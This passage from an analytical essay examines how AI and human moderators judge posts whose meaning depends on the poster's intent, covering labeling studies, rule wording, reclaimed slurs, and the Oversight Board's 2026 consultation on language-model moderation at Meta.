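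Suvarna and colleagues scored moderation tools against the members' labels. The existing tools averaged 63.6% accuracy overall and 59.6% on posts with an added conversation. About 40% of the posts in the collection were labelled toxic, so a program that labelled every post harmless would score about 60% on a similar mix. A small model trained on the team's own data beat the best existing tool by 5.5 percentage points overall and by 9 points on posts with a conversation. It had an advantage over the existing tools because it was trained on labels from the same kind of people whose labels were used to score it.

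The added conversations reduced disagreement between outsiders and group members over posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups. Perhaps outsiders learned what the conversation was about without learning how members of the group would interpret it.

However, a language model had also written the original posts, so there was no poster to ask what a word meant, and a member of the group who reads a post is still a third-party judge. The result is good evidence that a panel of outsiders is a poor substitute for the people a post is about. To study reclaimed slurs, researchers would also need real posts, with each poster labeling how they had used the word. They could then test moderators and models with and without telling them that the poster belonged to the group.

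### When the poster's intent matters

A platform can reply that its rules are there to protect readers, so what the poster meant is often irrelevant. If someone publishes a stranger's home address, other people can turn up at the door whatever the poster's reason. Moderators don't need to know that reason, and asking for it would only delay the removal. For a rule like this, not knowing the poster's purpose doesn't limit how accurate moderators' judgments can be.

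This seems right for some rules and wrong for others. The table gives typical forms of such rules, though the wording varies by platform.

| Rule | What decides the case | Can the poster's purpose change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| No private addresses | What the post reveals | No |
| No links that steal passwords | What the linked page does | No |
| No threats | Whether the poster is serious, or whether a reasonable reader would be afraid | Only under the first wording |
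| Satire is allowed | Whether the post mocks the view it voices | Yes |
| Condemnation and reporting are allowed | Why the post repeats the offensive material | Yes |
| Reclaimed slurs are allowed | Whether the poster belongs to the group, and how they use the word | Yes |

The context a moderator needs to judge a threat depends on how the rule is worded. "I'm going to kill you" may be banter between friends playing a video game. If the rule is about serious intent, the moderator needs to know about the game and the friendship. If it is about how a reasonable reader would react, the moderator needs to know what readers can see, which may include the game but not the friendship. A panel of ordinary readers is a sensible source of labels for the second rule, and estimates of the share of a group that would find a comment toxic could also help.

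The rule also determines what an error rate means. Suppose 100 short posts repeat the same slur, 60 to insult someone and 40 to condemn its use, and nothing in the posts distinguishes the two. An AI system removes them all, and senior reviewers who see only the posts agree with every decision. The system made no mistakes if the rule bans the word outright, but 40 if the rule allows posts that condemn its use. Comparing the system with the senior reviewers would show no mistakes in either case.

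Asking the posters would not settle these cases, because posters have a reason to lie. The author who wanted a cuddly teddy bear had nothing to gain by misreporting that, but someone facing a ban may well say that an insult was a joke. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warns that people use humour, disclaimers and coded language to make hateful posts look harmless. One of its examples is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice-box emoji as a code for Jews. A platform should not restore that video just because its poster says it was satire.

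So a first-party label is less reliable in moderation than for image preferences, at least when the platform might act on it. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking posters about their own posts when the answer has no consequences for them. *iSarcasm* did this with tweets. Platforms can also check some claims without trusting the poster. The surrounding conversation may show that a post was quoting someone, and login records may show that an account was hacked.

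A platform could instead require posters to make an allowed purpose clear in the post itself. Moderators and AI systems would then have most of what they need to judge it. But people who write for friends or their own group often leave out explanations their readers don't need, so they would lose more posts under this rule than people who write for strangers.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

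The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts and can overturn them, has dealt with several disputes over a post's purpose. A post about an eating disorder may contain many of the same words and images whether it is meant to warn against the disorder or encourage it. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes two cases about posts that raised awareness of eating disorders. In both, the Board warned that Meta could wrongly remove speech in the public interest when engagement surges during an awareness week. In another set of cases, it found that Meta's systems had failed to protect independent journalism in Somaliland.

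Meta's reference decisions can also change. The Oversight Board publishes a "summary" decision when Meta reverses itself after the Board has selected a post for review, as happened in 2026 with an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva. An AI system that had left the video up would have been counted as wrong under Meta's first decision but right under its second. Because the Board chooses which cases to review, its cases can't show how often Meta reverses itself.

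When Meta announced its plans in March, the Board's co-chairs responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possibility that fewer posts would be wrongly removed and that human reviewers would see less disturbing material. They also wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Meta's later figures of 13% and 10% are averages, so they don't meet that request.

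On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on using language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass cases to people, and how they can analyse context without bias or invented facts. It also asks about languages with little training data, images and video, explanations and appeals for users, and auditing methods.

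CyberWell's submission deals mostly with harmful posts that a system might miss, while the complaints about Meta deal mostly with harmless posts and accounts that it removed. A system can reduce either problem while making the other worse, so the Board would need figures for both. The number of successful appeals would help, but many people never appeal, and a reviewer who lacks the poster's context may repeat the original mistake. The Board could learn more from a random sample of removed posts, each with the surrounding conversation, the account history, and an explanation from the poster, which would be checked where possible. Experienced reviewers and the AI system could each judge the posts before and after seeing this material.

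The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on that access for a report with guidance for the whole industry. It is therefore better placed than outside researchers to find out what Meta counted as a mistake. Other people's ability to check the answer will depend on how much of the evidence Meta lets the Board publish.
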